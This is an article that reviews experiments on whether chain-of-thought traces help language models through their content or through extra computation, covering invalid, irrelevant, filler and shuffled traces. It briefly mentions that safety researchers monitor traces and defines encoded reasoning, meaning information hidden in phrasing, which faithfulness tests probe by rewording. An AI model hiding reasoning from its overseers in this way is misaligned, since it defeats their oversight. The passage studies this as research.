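# Do Reasoning Tokens Help Because of What They Say? Evidence from Chain-of-Thought Prompting and Training Studies

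## What does the question mean, and what would answer it?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process with the longer text. A model can answer a question straight away or write intermediate steps first, and on many kinds of problem these steps raise the number of correct answers. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, placed eight worked solutions before each test question, and the largest models more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems.

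The tokens a model writes between the question and its final answer are called a chain of thought, a rationale, a scratchpad or, more neutrally, a *trace*. Developers now train models to write traces many pages long, and safety researchers read those traces for signs of misbehaviour. When writing a trace raises accuracy, the reason may be that its steps are good, but it may also be something else that writing a trace changes.

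### Computation and information arrive together

In a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, information flows up through a fixed stack of layers and from earlier tokens to later ones. A result from a high layer can get back to a low one only if the model writes it out as a token, which then enters at the bottom of the stack on the next pass. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, estimated how much sequential calculation a model can do between one written token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, their upper bound is a chain of 11,662 elementary operations, so any longer chain has to pass through the written tokens.

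So a trace gives the model more room to compute, and it also leaves text to read. Once "74" is written down, the model can use it without working it out again, and so can a person reading the trace. Wei and colleagues listed these as separate advantages of the method: it allows additional computation for problems with more steps, and it suggests how the model might have reached its answer. A row of dots would provide some of the additional computation but almost no information to read.

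Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, name the two rival explanations. The *semantic-trace hypothesis* is that reasoning traces help because they state useful facts, operations and intermediate values. The *forward-pass-computation hypothesis* is that traces help mainly because extra tokens let the model do more computation before it must commit to an answer.

A little notation makes the disagreement precise. Let x be the question, r a trace and y an answer. Then

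p(y | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) · p(y | x, r)

The left-hand side is the probability that a model answers y after writing a trace. To calculate it, we multiply the chance of writing each possible trace by the chance of then answering y, and add up the results. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, with z for the trace, and warn that this probability differs from the probability that the same model answers y directly. To measure what traces add, an experimenter therefore needs a separate no-trace baseline, which is a model prompted or trained to answer at once.

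We can now define what it means for the content of a trace r to matter. Suppose we build a substitute r′ that has the same length and general look as r but gives a reader different information about x, or none. If the model is less likely to answer correctly after r′ than after r, content matters for that model on that question. If the model does equally well after both, and better than the no-trace baseline, the benefit comes from something r and r′ share. Content can also matter during training. Both factors on the right depend on the model's weights, so training on r′ instead of r may produce a model with different probabilities throughout.

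*Semantic content* here means what a reader who knows the language or notation can learn about the problem from the trace. It excludes information that is hidden in punctuation or word choice and that only the model can use. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls the possible use of such information *encoded reasoning* and tests for it by rewording traces.

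### Four things a trace may supply

The two hypotheses are too coarse for most of the experiments. At least four ingredients can come apart.

Any token after the question gives the model **an extra position to compute in**. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that meaningless filler raised accuracy in some open-weight models when it came between the question and the answer, but not when it came before the question. That fits the computational explanation, since a model cannot use positions before the question to work on it.

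**A familiar format.** Models learn from text in which certain openings and layouts precede careful solutions, and this format alone may prompt a model to produce one. In part of the training data for the open model Olmo-3-7B, 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces begin with "Okay". *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that editing this data and retraining the model changes which tokens elicit reasoning. A word like "Okay" contains no information about the problem, so neither hypothesis accounts for this benefit.

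**Information relevant to this problem.** Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, call part of a trace relevant, even if it is wrong, when it draws on the corresponding part of the question: the same numbers or names, the same relations, and an attempt to find what the question asks for.

**Correct steps.** A *valid* trace is one in which every step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) distinguish four criteria for a step: whether it agrees with the given facts (groundedness), makes no error in inference (validity), has what it needs from earlier steps (coherence), and contributes to a correct final answer (utility).

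Validity and utility are the pair that people most often run together. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark on which 51.8% of the correct answers to olympiad-level maths problems came with an invalid trace. They also give a formula for utility, which in the notation above is

log p₁(y | x, r) − log p₀(y | x)

where p₁ comes from a model trained to predict the answer from question and trace, and p₀ from one trained on the question alone. The score is high when the trace makes a hard answer easy to predict. A trace consisting of one false step followed by the right answer would do very well on it.

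Researchers also differ in how strictly they check validity. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends mechanical checks over judgments of plausibility wherever the domain allows them. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, apply such a check to synthetic word problems. Their program verifies that each name in a trace is defined before it is used, that each step uses exactly the quantities the problem prescribes, that the arithmetic is right and that the trace ends at the quantity to be found. Any error makes the whole trace invalid, even reading the wrong quantity when it happens to have the right value. "Invalid" in their results can therefore mean anything from a small defect to complete nonsense, and readers need the breakdown to tell which.

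### One problem, seven traces

A small problem used by Wang, Min and colleagues illustrates how the controls differ. Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42. Together they eat 35. How many are left? The answer is 39, and it takes two steps. The wordings below are simplified, and the swapped trace belongs to a problem from Wei and colleagues about Roger buying tennis balls.

| Condition | Trace | Useful comparison | What the difference isolates |
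|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | They start with 32 + 42 = 74. Eating 35 leaves 74 − 35 = 39. | Wrong but relevant | Correct steps |
| Wrong but relevant | Her sister has 42 − 32 = 10 more. Adding 35 gives 45. | Swapped | Information about this problem |
| Shuffled | Eating 35 leaves 74 − 35 = 39. They start with 32 + 42 = 74. | Correct | Order of the steps |
| Swapped | Two cans hold 2 × 3 = 6 balls. With the 5 from before, that makes 11. | Filler | Familiar format |
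| Filler | . . . . . . . . . . | Absent | Extra positions |
| Absent | (none) | | The baseline |
| After the answer | 39. They start with 32 + 42 = 74. Eating 35 leaves 39. | Correct | Whether the answer can draw on the trace |

In the last row, the trace comes after the answer and cannot influence it, because a language model reads only what comes before. Examples in this format can still help the model draw on relevant knowledge, and Wei and colleagues included the condition to see whether that was all their prompts did. To isolate the effect of computation, they used one dot for each character in the needed equation. They also tested the equation alone to see whether the surrounding prose added anything.

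These controls are easy to get slightly wrong. The correct trace and the shuffled one both contain "39", so a model could score well by copying that number. Wang and Reid guard against this by replacing the numbers in a trace with placeholders before the model answers. When a trace is swapped in an example or a training set, the original answer should also stay the same, so that a trace about tennis balls is followed by 39. In the condition where Wang, Min and colleagues remove all relevance, the example about Leah ends in 21. Its trace is irrelevant and its answer is wrong, so either could cause a loss of accuracy.

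### Splitting the gain

Four of the comparisons form a chain from no trace to a correct one. If each word stands for the answer accuracy in that condition, and "corrupted" for the wrong but relevant trace,

correct − none = (filler − none) + (swapped − filler) + (corrupted − swapped) + (correct − corrupted)

The middle terms cancel, so the equation always holds. It splits the gain into parts due to positions, format, relevant information and correctness. Hardly any study runs every condition, so the equation is most useful for spotting which term a study hasn't measured. For example, a paper that only compares correct traces with no traces measures the total gain on the left-hand side, but not how much each part contributes.

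The four terms can be read as four causes only if two more conditions hold. First, the traces must have the same length, or the later terms will include some of the effect of positions. *Ablate-to-Validate* (2026), a study of extra tokens in models that handle images and text, recommends changing the content while keeping the placement and token budget fixed. Second, the models must have had comparable training. A model that was never trained on long rows of dots may do badly on them because they are unfamiliar, and filler − none would then measure the effect of unfamiliarity as well as that of computation.

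Even in a well-matched experiment the terms can be negative, and their sizes depend on choices the experimenter makes. Puduppully and colleagues trained small models from scratch under several of these conditions. They had no filler condition, so the first two terms merge into swapped − none. Their corrupted traces keep the right names and numbers but scramble the tokens of the opening sentences. On problems that need ten operations, accuracy was 100% with correct traces and 58.2% with none, and the gain of 41.8 points splits like this:

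| Term (percentage points) | 30% of sentences scrambled | 75% of sentences scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped − none | −21.6 | −21.6 |
| Corrupted − swapped | +58.8 | +14.9 |
| Correct − corrupted | +4.6 | +48.5 |
| Correct − none | +41.8 | +41.8 |

With light scrambling, correctness seems to contribute almost nothing, and relevant information seems to account for nearly all of the benefit. Heavy scrambling reverses that ranking. The correct traces are the same in both columns, so the reversal comes only from how much the control was damaged. Any report that "corrupted traces work almost as well" should therefore describe the corruption.

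Swapped traces did worse than no trace here. Length does not seem to be the reason, because across the whole training range, swaps matched for the number of operations scored 81.4%, compared with 81.7% for random swaps.

The four ingredients also may not act independently. Extra positions may help little until there is an intermediate result to carry forward, and correct steps require relevant information. Where the ingredients can be added in a different order, each could account for a different share of the same total effect.

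### Where the change happens

An experimenter can put a bad trace in a prompt's examples, in the training data, or in the model's own reasoning just before it answers, and the same bad trace means something different in each place.

Changing the *examples in a prompt* does not change the model's weights. The model reads the altered examples and then writes its own trace for the new question, which may look nothing like them. Wang, Min and colleagues showed a model examples with invalid reasoning, but when it reached the right answer, its own trace was almost always valid. This shows that the examples need not be valid, but it provides very little evidence about whether the model could reach right answers with invalid traces of its own, because almost none of its right answers followed one. Wang and Reid raise the same objection to studies that lengthen the examples, because doing so changes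 more about the model's traces than their length.

Changing the *training data* changes the model itself. A model trained on traces swapped between problems learns to write traces that belong to other problems. These contain no information about the answer, so training pushes the model to find the answer another way. If it succeeds, relevant content isn't necessary for a model trained this way, but a model trained on correct traces may still depend heavily on them.

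Changing the *model's own trace at answer time* comes closest to the definition above, because the weights and question stay fixed while r becomes r′. Lanham and colleagues cut the trace short or inserted a mistake to test whether the conclusion was already settled. They also reworded the trace to check for information hidden in the phrasing, and replaced it with filler to test whether the extra computation alone helped. The mistake test is less direct than it sounds, because the model writes the rest of the trace after the inserted error and can recover from it.

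The weakness of this approach is that the model has to read text it would not normally have written. In a pilot, Wang and Reid checked 335 reworded, longer traces with a test that accepts or rejects each token by comparing it with the model's own predictions. The test rejected the first token of every trace. If accuracy falls after an intervention like this, the cause may be bad content or just that the text is unfamiliar to the model.

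A finding about reasoning in one place, such as the prompt, does not apply to reasoning in another without further argument. For example, the same model can tolerate invalid reasoning in its prompt but not in the reasoning it generates when answering.

### The claim to check

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) train maze-solving models on traces from other mazes. They grant that in earlier studies, post-training, the stage that follows a model's general training on text, raised answer accuracy. But those studies, they write in the 2026 journal version, "neither evaluate the trace accuracy" nor "explicitly attempt to train on incorrect or irrelevant traces". They conclude that it remains open whether the meaning of the traces produced the gains.

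They cite ten works for this:

- Zelikman and colleagues (2022), *STaR*
- Lightman and colleagues (2023), *Let's Verify Step by Step*
- Sun (2023), *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs*
- Lambert and colleagues (2024), *Tülu 3*
- Yuan and colleagues (2024), *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*
- Arora and Zanette (2025), *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*
- Guo and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1*
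- Li and colleagues (2025), *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*
- Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), *s1*
- Yu and colleagues (2025), *DAPO*

The sentence claims that each paper did not check its traces, did not train on incorrect ones, and did not train on irrelevant ones. Each of these claims can be true or false of a given paper. Some entries look doubtful at first sight. Lightman and colleagues released a large set of labels marking individual solution steps as right or wrong, so it is hard to say that they did not evaluate traces. The full title of the paper by Li and colleagues states that structure matters, not content, which would be a strange conclusion to reach without having damaged the content of some traces.

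## What did the prompting experiments test?

Most of the ten works on that list trained models. Researchers who only prompted models had been testing wrong, irrelevant and empty traces since 2022. Most of their experiments put the bad trace in the prompt's worked examples, and the model then wrote its own trace before answering. What these results show depends heavily on the trace the model wrote, which only some of the researchers checked.

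### Equations, dots and late explanations

In the paper that introduced chain-of-thought prompting, Wei and colleagues varied the worked solutions in the prompt's examples. They replaced them with equations alone or with equally long rows of dots, or moved them after the answer. A model tends to imitate the format of its examples, so these prompts lead it to write an equation, write a row of dots or answer immediately.

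The table gives the accuracy of LaMDA 137B, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. MAWPS is a collection of maths word problems, many of which need only one or two steps. In the coin-flip task, each of several people either flips a coin or leaves it alone, and the model has to determine whether the coin is still heads up. In the last-letter task, the model joins the last letters of the words in a name.

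| What the examples contain | GSM8K | MAWPS | Coin flips | Last letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 43.2 | 49.0 | 5.8 |
| Worked solution, then answer | 14.3 | 57.9 | 99.6 | 77.5 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 50.1 | not run | not run |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 41.3 | 50.7 | 7.2 |
| Answer, then worked solution | 6.1 | 43.6 | 50.2 | 0.0 |

Having the model write dots instead of worked solutions did not improve its accuracy. On coin-flip problems, where guessing gets half the answers right, worked solutions raised accuracy from chance to nearly perfect, while dots left it at chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that variable computation by itself does not explain the method's success.

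That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. Nobody had trained LaMDA to use dots, so they may have failed only because they were unfamiliar. Some later models do gain from filler. The rows of dots were also short. The worked solution about Roger's tennis balls has 21 words, numbers and symbols, while the equation 5 + 2 × 3 = 11 has eight characters without its spaces. Many models also process several dots in a row as a single token. LaMDA therefore had far fewer extra positions with dots than with a real trace, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same number of positions would have helped.

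The comparison between dots and equations is more informative because the two have the same number of characters, but only the equation contains information about the problem. Equations scored 8.8 points higher than dots on MAWPS, and 7.1 and 6.5 points higher on SVAMP and ASDiv, two other sets of word problems. Equations are more familiar to the model than dots, so format may explain some of the difference, but short, relevant content clearly helped in a way that equally short filler did not.

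On GSM8K, writing an equation before the answer helped no more than writing dots. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of turning these questions directly into a single equation. In one question, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of table tennis and 25% more in the next 20. LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6 when prompted for an equation, but when prompted for a full solution, it calculated 4 × 1.25 = 5 for the second period and reached the correct total of 9. Writing in prose let the model work out what "25% more" referred to before calculating.

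Other studies often place explanations after the answer, and Wei and colleagues cite Lampinen and colleagues (2022) as an example. On every task in the table, LaMDA did no better with the reversed prompt, which puts the steps after the answer, than with bare answers, even though the reversed prompt contains the same words as the normal one. The steps helped when they were available before the answer.

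### A sentence that starts the trace

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the examples from the prompt. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model continue, and then added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to get a final answer. With text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on the multi-step arithmetic problems of MultiArith and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K.

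The opening sentence contains no information about the problem, so the researchers could replace it with others and compare the results. They tested sixteen openings on MultiArith. The single word "First," reached 77.3% accuracy, almost as high as the full sentence, while "Let's think" reached 57.5%. Irrelevant openings all scored below the 17.7% baseline: 17.5% for a remark about a good restaurant nearby, 15.5% for "Abrakadabra!" and 13.1% for "It's a beautiful day." Misleading openings included "Don't think. Just feel.", which scored 18.8%, and a clause about the earth being round, which scored 9.3%.

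This is good evidence for the format ingredient. A word that often begins a step-by-step solution is enough to make the model produce one, while arbitrary words in the same place are not. It is much weaker evidence about irrelevant traces, because the researchers controlled only the opening words and the model wrote the rest. After "It's a beautiful day." the model may have gone straight to an answer, in which case the low score reflects a missing trace rather than an irrelevant one. The score for "Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer" (18.7%) is hard to interpret for a different reason, since a model that follows the instruction perfectly should score zero.

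The same paper gave early evidence that a baseline's wording can change the apparent benefit of reasoning. On coin flips, the model scored 12.8% when asked for a direct answer with one closing phrase and 53.8% with the plainer "The answer is". When it wrote out its reasoning first, it scored 91.4% and 87.8% with the same two phrases. The apparent gain was therefore 78.6 points with the first phrase and 34.0 with the second, though neither phrase has anything to do with reasoning. On GSM8K, the choice of phrase barely mattered.

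### Worked examples with bad logic

If models learn how to reason from the examples in a prompt, then examples with broken logic should ruin their performance. Wang and colleagues tested this by rewriting every example by hand. They kept the opening statements, which only repeat facts from the question, and changed everything after them. In the full version of the example about Leah's chocolates, the trace reaches 45, then subtracts 6, a number that appears nowhere in the problem, to get the correct answer of 39. Seven of the eight rewritten maths examples reach the right answer through similarly invalid steps. The eighth, about golf balls, ends in 37 instead of 33.

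The experiments first tested text-davinci-002 on 800 GSM8K problems. They then tested a later version, text-davinci-003, as well as Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM whose further training included written reasoning on this kind of task. The last column below shows the share of the gain over direct answering that remains when the examples are invalid.

| Model | Answers only | Valid examples | Invalid examples | Gain kept |
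|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 15.4 | 48.5 | 39.5 | 73% |
| text-davinci-003 | 15.2 | 54.5 | 51.5 | 92% |
| PaLM | 15.0 | 37.0 | 31.8 | 76% |
| Flan-PaLM | 21.8 | 63.8 | 64.4 | 101% |

Wang and colleagues' headline figure is that invalid examples achieve "over 80-90%" of the performance of valid ones. This is the ratio of the two scores (39.5 / 48.5 = 81%), so it includes problems the model could solve without any reasoning trace. By the same measure, answering directly achieves 32% of the performance of chain-of-thought prompting. A fairer measure is the share of the gain over direct answering that invalid examples preserve, which is about three quarters for text-davinci-002.

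They also argue that there is probably no systematic difference between the two conditions, because text-davinci-002 solved some problems only with the invalid examples. But their counts suggest that the valid prompt works better. Of the 196 problems the model solved with only one of the two prompts, it solved 134 with the valid prompt and 62 with the invalid one. If the prompts were equally good, a split that uneven would come up less than once in a million tries.

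So the valid prompt was better for this model, but it's less certain that its validity was the reason. Each condition used a single set of examples, and sets of examples differ even when all of them are valid. Wei and colleagues had three people write solutions to the same eight problems, and also tried a terser set and three sets drawn from GSM8K. LaMDA's accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 11.1% to 17.6% across these prompts, and on coin flips, two of the writers' prompts gave accuracies 28 points apart. Ordinary differences in wording can therefore produce a 9-point loss on some tasks. We'd need several valid and several invalid sets to separate the effect of validity from that of other differences between prompts.

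In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) damaged their examples less, by putting in false statements such as 5 + 3 = 7. On GSM8K, the accuracy of PaLM-62B, a smaller version of PaLM, fell from 27.4% to 24.4%, still above the 10.1% it got with direct answers. Its accuracy barely changed on questions about dates (45.2% to 44.8%) and rose on sorting numbers (60.6% to 64.8%).

The results were very different on the fourth task, in which the model had to judge whether a sentence such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line" is plausible. A normal trace names the player's sport and the activity's sport, and the answer is yes if they match. When the examples named the wrong sport, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 46.0%, far below the 71.1% for direct answers and slightly below guessing. This is probably because an example with mismatched sports and the answer "yes" teaches the opposite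 of the correct rule. A false sum in an arithmetic example leaves the method recognisable, and the model can already add. But comparing the sports is the whole method in this task, so the wrong examples changed how the model answered new questions.

Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models*, changed only one step in each example. In the printed example, Joan has 10 books and Tom has 38, and the trace contains "10 + 8 = 48" and then the correct "10 + 38 = 48". They report that such errors hardly affected arithmetic in GPT-3.5 but often disrupted the reasoning on coin-flip problems, and they conclude that the length of a trace matters more than its accuracy. The printed example supports this conclusion only very weakly, because the trace corrects the error in the next sentence.

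Another part of their paper reports a harsher test, which they describe as changing the questions. In the printed example, Wendy now has 66 pictures and puts 89 of them in one album. The trace starts from 54 pictures and ends with 7 in each album, and the listed answer is still 2, so the question, trace and answer are all inconsistent with one another. But accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 64.7% to 62.1% with handwritten examples, and from 65.8% to 63.5% with automatically generated ones. Accuracy was 30.4% with neither examples nor a request to reason.

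Critics objected that results like these came from a few fairly easy tasks. In response, *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's Codex on all 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, on which earlier models had scored below the average human rater. Each prompt had three examples, all with valid reasoning, all with invalid reasoning, or all with answers alone. Averaged over the tasks, Codex scored highest with valid reasoning, slightly lower with invalid reasoning, and lowest with answers alone. The order varied a lot between individual tasks.

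One of the paper's invalid examples evaluates the logical expression "not ((not not True))". The trace gives the correct order of operations but then drops a "not" twice, each time on the grounds that English does not allow multiple negatives. The two errors cancel out, so the final answer, False, is right, though a model that adopted this rule would get "not not True" wrong. Because the example is partly sound, the phrase "completely illogical" in the paper's conclusion overstates how flawed it is.

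While preparing their prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues found that at least three of the published "valid" prompts already contained errors. One arithmetic solution changed −41 to −61 without explanation, multiplied it by −3 and got 123. The original authors confirmed the mistakes. Earlier tests with these prompts had therefore included some invalid reasoning unnoticed.

### Relevance and order

If the logic of the examples contributes fairly little to the gain, something else about them must account for it. To find out what, Wang and colleagues returned to the valid examples and damaged one property at a time. They made the numbers irrelevant by replacing those from the question with random ones and redoing the arithmetic, so that Leah starts with 19 chocolates and her sister with 31. They made the wording irrelevant by taking it from the solution to another problem, so that the calculation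 32 + 42 = 74 now concerns the length of Patricia's hair. They destroyed the order by shuffling the numbers, the wording or both.

They also measured the quality of the model's own traces, using text-davinci-002 on GSM8K. The middle column gives an F1 score for how well the numbers in those traces match the intermediate results that a correct solution has to derive. This score penalises both missing and extra numbers.

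| Examples in the prompt | Match of derived numbers (F1) | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 48.3 | 48.5 |
| Invalid steps | 43.9 | 39.5 |
| Numbers out of order | 39.2 | 35.8 |
| Irrelevant wording | 34.0 | 32.8 |
| Numbers and wording out of order | 29.4 | 23.1 |
| Wording out of order | 28.3 | 25.8 |
| Irrelevant numbers | 26.2 | 27.5 |
| Irrelevant numbers and wording | 11.9 | 11.0 |

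Every other kind of damage lowered the score more than invalid logic did. The examples in the last row contain valid reasoning about a different problem, and with them the model scored below the 15.4% it reached with no traces. When the examples contained invalid reasoning about the right problem, the model scored more than three times as high as in the last row.

Some of that difference may come from the wrong answers in the examples with random numbers, since all but one of the examples with invalid steps keep the right answer. The examples with irrelevant wording don't have this problem, because the answer to the question about Patricia's hair is still 39. With those examples, the model kept about half of its gain.

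Kojima and colleagues had already put worked examples from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, in front of maths problems. Each example reasoned about its own question, so nothing in the prompt suggested ignoring the question. Accuracy on MultiArith was 27.0%, against 17.7% with no examples and 88.2% with worked arithmetic examples. On AQUA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, it was 31.9%, against 22.4% with no examples and 39.0% with worked algebra examples. The borrowed examples therefore produced 13% of the gain from same-task examples on MultiArith and 57% on AQUA-RAT. Kojima and colleagues attribute the difference to the matching answer format. On both tests, accuracy was higher when the prompt had no examples and just added "Let's think step by step".

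Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh divided the examples into symbols (such as numbers and names), patterns (such as equations) and text. On GSM8K, PaLM-62B scored 25.7% when Greek letters replaced the numbers, so that Shawn has α toys and gets λ more, close to the 27.4% it scored with ordinary examples. Removing only the equation gave 21.5%. Leaving only the equation gave 10.0%, no better than a direct answer, which agrees with Wei and colleagues' finding for LaMDA. When the examples paired a question about toys with a trace about cookies, accuracy was 16.6%.

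In the experiment with Greek letters, the researchers changed the questions to match the traces, so most of the altered traces are still correct, as Wang and colleagues point out. For example, α + λ = π correctly describes what to do with Shawn's toys. The example contains no actual arithmetic, but the model could evidently do that on its own. The result therefore doesn't show that the content of a trace is unimportant.

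### Longer examples

Jin and colleagues make the most direct case that length itself helps. They had GPT-4 add steps to the worked examples without adding new information about the task. The added steps restate the question, explain a word, summarise progress so far, check the result or set up an equation. With GPT-3.5, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 64.7% to 70.1% for handwritten examples and from 65.8% to 78.8% for automatically generated ones. Across eight datasets and both kinds of example, 13 of the 16 scores went up. The reported scores use the best number of steps for each dataset, so the gains are somewhat inflated.

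The researchers also report that the model's responses followed the patterns of the added steps, which undermines the claim that only length changed. In one response in their appendix, GPT-3.5 is asked to join the last letters of four names, and it starts with the useful observation that four words will give a four-letter answer. Setting up an equation or checking a result is also useful, so a model that copies these steps writes a trace that has more useful content as well as more words. A test of length alone would have to add sentences that don't help solve the problem, and then confirm that the model's own traces grew by sentences of the same kind.

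Their opposite experiment has a similar weakness. They had GPT-4 merge neighbouring sentences in the examples without losing information, and accuracy dropped to roughly the level without examples. Other studies did not find such a drop with shorter examples. Wei and colleagues' terse examples lowered LaMDA's accuracy on GSM8K from 14.3% to 11.1%, but raised it by between one and two points on SVAMP, ASDiv and MAWPS. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh cut the text and patterns in their examples by over 20% and got equal or slightly better results. If length were the main reason the examples help, cutting a fifth of it should have lowered accuracy at least a little.

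### What the models wrote for themselves

To learn whether a model can reach right answers by way of bad reasoning, somebody has to read what it generated.

Wei and colleagues read 50 traces that LaMDA had produced on GSM8K with ordinary prompts and that had led to right answers. All were logically and mathematically sound except for two that were right by coincidence, according to the main text, or one, according to the appendix. In the coincidental case, the problem was to find how many of 36 penguins are left after a third go swimming and another third go to eat. The trace calculates twice that a third is 12, never subtracts anything, and answers 12, which happens to be right. Wei and colleagues also read 50 traces that had led to wrong answers. Of these, 46% were correct apart from a minor mistake, and 54% had major errors.

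Valid traces and right answers were thus strongly correlated, at least on problems where the answer is a number. But Wei and colleagues warn that a model can easily get yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions right after faulty reasoning. Many of the tasks in BIG-Bench Hard use these formats, and Schaeffer and colleagues scored only the final answers. We therefore can't tell from their results whether Codex ignored the bad logic in its examples or copied it and was right anyway.

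Wang and colleagues read the traces the model generated in several of their conditions. After invalid examples, right answers almost always came with valid steps, so the model hadn't picked up the bad logic. But after examples with irrelevant numbers and wording, 15 of 20 traces were also irrelevant, and many were about the same few subjects, such as cats and dogs or passengers and buses. After examples with shuffled wording, 14 of 20 traces were out of order too.

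The model copied irrelevance and disorder from its examples, but not invalidity. Its accuracy held up well in the condition where its traces were still good and fell in the conditions where they got worse. The table above shows a similar pattern across the eight prompts. Prompts that led to better numbers in the generated traces mostly led to more right answers, although the order is reversed among the three prompts with F1 scores between 26 and 30. A title like *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* suggests nearly the opposite lesson.

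This evidence is still only correlational. The final result is usually among the numbers that a correct GSM8K solution has to derive, so the two columns are bound to agree somewhat. A confusing prompt may also harm the trace and the answer independently. The link is weaker with text-davinci-003, whose traces matched the correct ones less well after prompts with irrelevant numbers than after prompts with shuffled wording (38.3 against 43.3), even though its accuracy was higher (47.2% against 41.9%).

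Wei and colleagues found that small models given worked examples write fluent but illogical traces, and that their accuracy tends to fall as a result. On GSM8K, a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters fell from 4.0% to 2.4%, and an 8-billion-parameter LaMDA fell from 3.2% to 1.6%. These models had the extra positions and the familiar format, but neither improved their accuracy. Small models may also be worse at using extra positions, so this result doesn't settle why their accuracy didn't improve.

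Another result suggests how much usable content a trace can hold even when its answer is wrong. Wei and colleagues ran the equations in their models' traces through a calculator and carried each corrected result forward into later equations. Accuracy rose from 12.5% to 28.3% on SVAMP for UL2 20B, an open model from Google, and from 57.9% to 69.3% on MAWPS for LaMDA 137B. In those extra cases, the written steps already contained the right plan and only the arithmetic was wrong. Because a program did the final calculation, the improvement shows what the trace contained but not how the model used it. Testing that requires editing the trace and letting the model continue, as later researchers did.

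### Models that reason without being asked

These experiments mostly used models from 2022, which needed an example or a trigger sentence before they would reason at length. Flan-PaLM was an early example of a model that had learned to do this in training. None of the seven ways Wang and colleagues damaged the examples in the prompt had a noticeable effect on it. Even when the examples contained irrelevant numbers and wording, it scored 64.5% on GSM8K, against 63.8% with valid examples, and its own traces matched the correct solutions almost as well as before. It kept reasoning as it had learned to, whatever the examples looked like. When altering the examples hardly alters a model's traces, we can't learn anything about traces from the experiment.

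With current models, the problem is now the baseline, because a model asked for a direct answer may reason anyway. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 published comparisons between reasoning and direct answers in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, and in 16 of them nothing prevented the model from reasoning in the "direct" condition. They then tested 29 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with two baselines. In the *requested* baseline, they asked for only the final answer. In the *forced* baseline, they wrote the beginning of the answer themselves and cut the model off after 16 more tokens.

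Many models did not comply with the request, and they gave long answers a third of the time even when told not to show any working "under any circumstances". On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, long answers to an ordinary request for the final answer were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers to the same questions and 46.9% for full step-by-step answers. For Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode off, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on these problems by 2.7 points over one baseline and 16.0 over the other.

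Examples can now lower accuracy, mainly because they stop models from writing out reasoning they would otherwise produce. Ariel and colleagues showed the models five solved GSM8K problems with answers but no working. This reduced accuracy by an average of 5.7 points compared with a bare request for the answer. The models almost stopped reasoning on their own, and the share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. When the models were forced to answer without reasoning, the same examples raised accuracy by 2.9 points.

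The baseline prompts in the older studies by Wei and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used examples with bare answers. Such prompts suppress reasoning even in models much more inclined to it, so the no-trace scores in these studies probably do reflect performance without reasoning. A study that simply asks a newer model for a short answer may not suppress its reasoning, and will tend to understate what traces contribute.

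Ariel and colleagues' data also bear on length, because some long answers contained reasoning and others only restated the question or added similar text. The researchers had a language model judge a sample of 2,525 answers, and it agreed with two human raters as well as the raters agreed with each other. On GSM8K, 63% of the long answers contained at least one step towards the solution that was not already in the question. The researchers then calculated how much more accurate each model was with requested answers than with forced ones. The share of answers with a real reasoning step explained 66% of the variation in this difference across models, and the share of merely long answers explained 41%.

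## Can tokens without meaning improve accuracy?

Rows of dots did not improve LaMDA's accuracy in 2022, but some later models answer more accurately after dots, counting sequences or placeholder text, even though these contain no information about the problem. The way a transformer passes information between positions limits these gains.

### What an extra position can do

If a model with 60 layers had to answer the problem about Leah's chocolates straight after a row of dots, it could do part of the calculation while processing a dot and store the result there. For example, it might work out 32 + 42 = 74 by layer 20. At the answer position, layer 21 can then pick up the 74, and the layers above it can subtract 35.

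But a result that appears in layer 20 is only available to layers above 20, however many dots follow. A hundred dots provide a hundred positions for computation, but every chain of steps still has to finish by layer 60. Filler therefore allows more calculations in parallel, but no extra steps in sequence.

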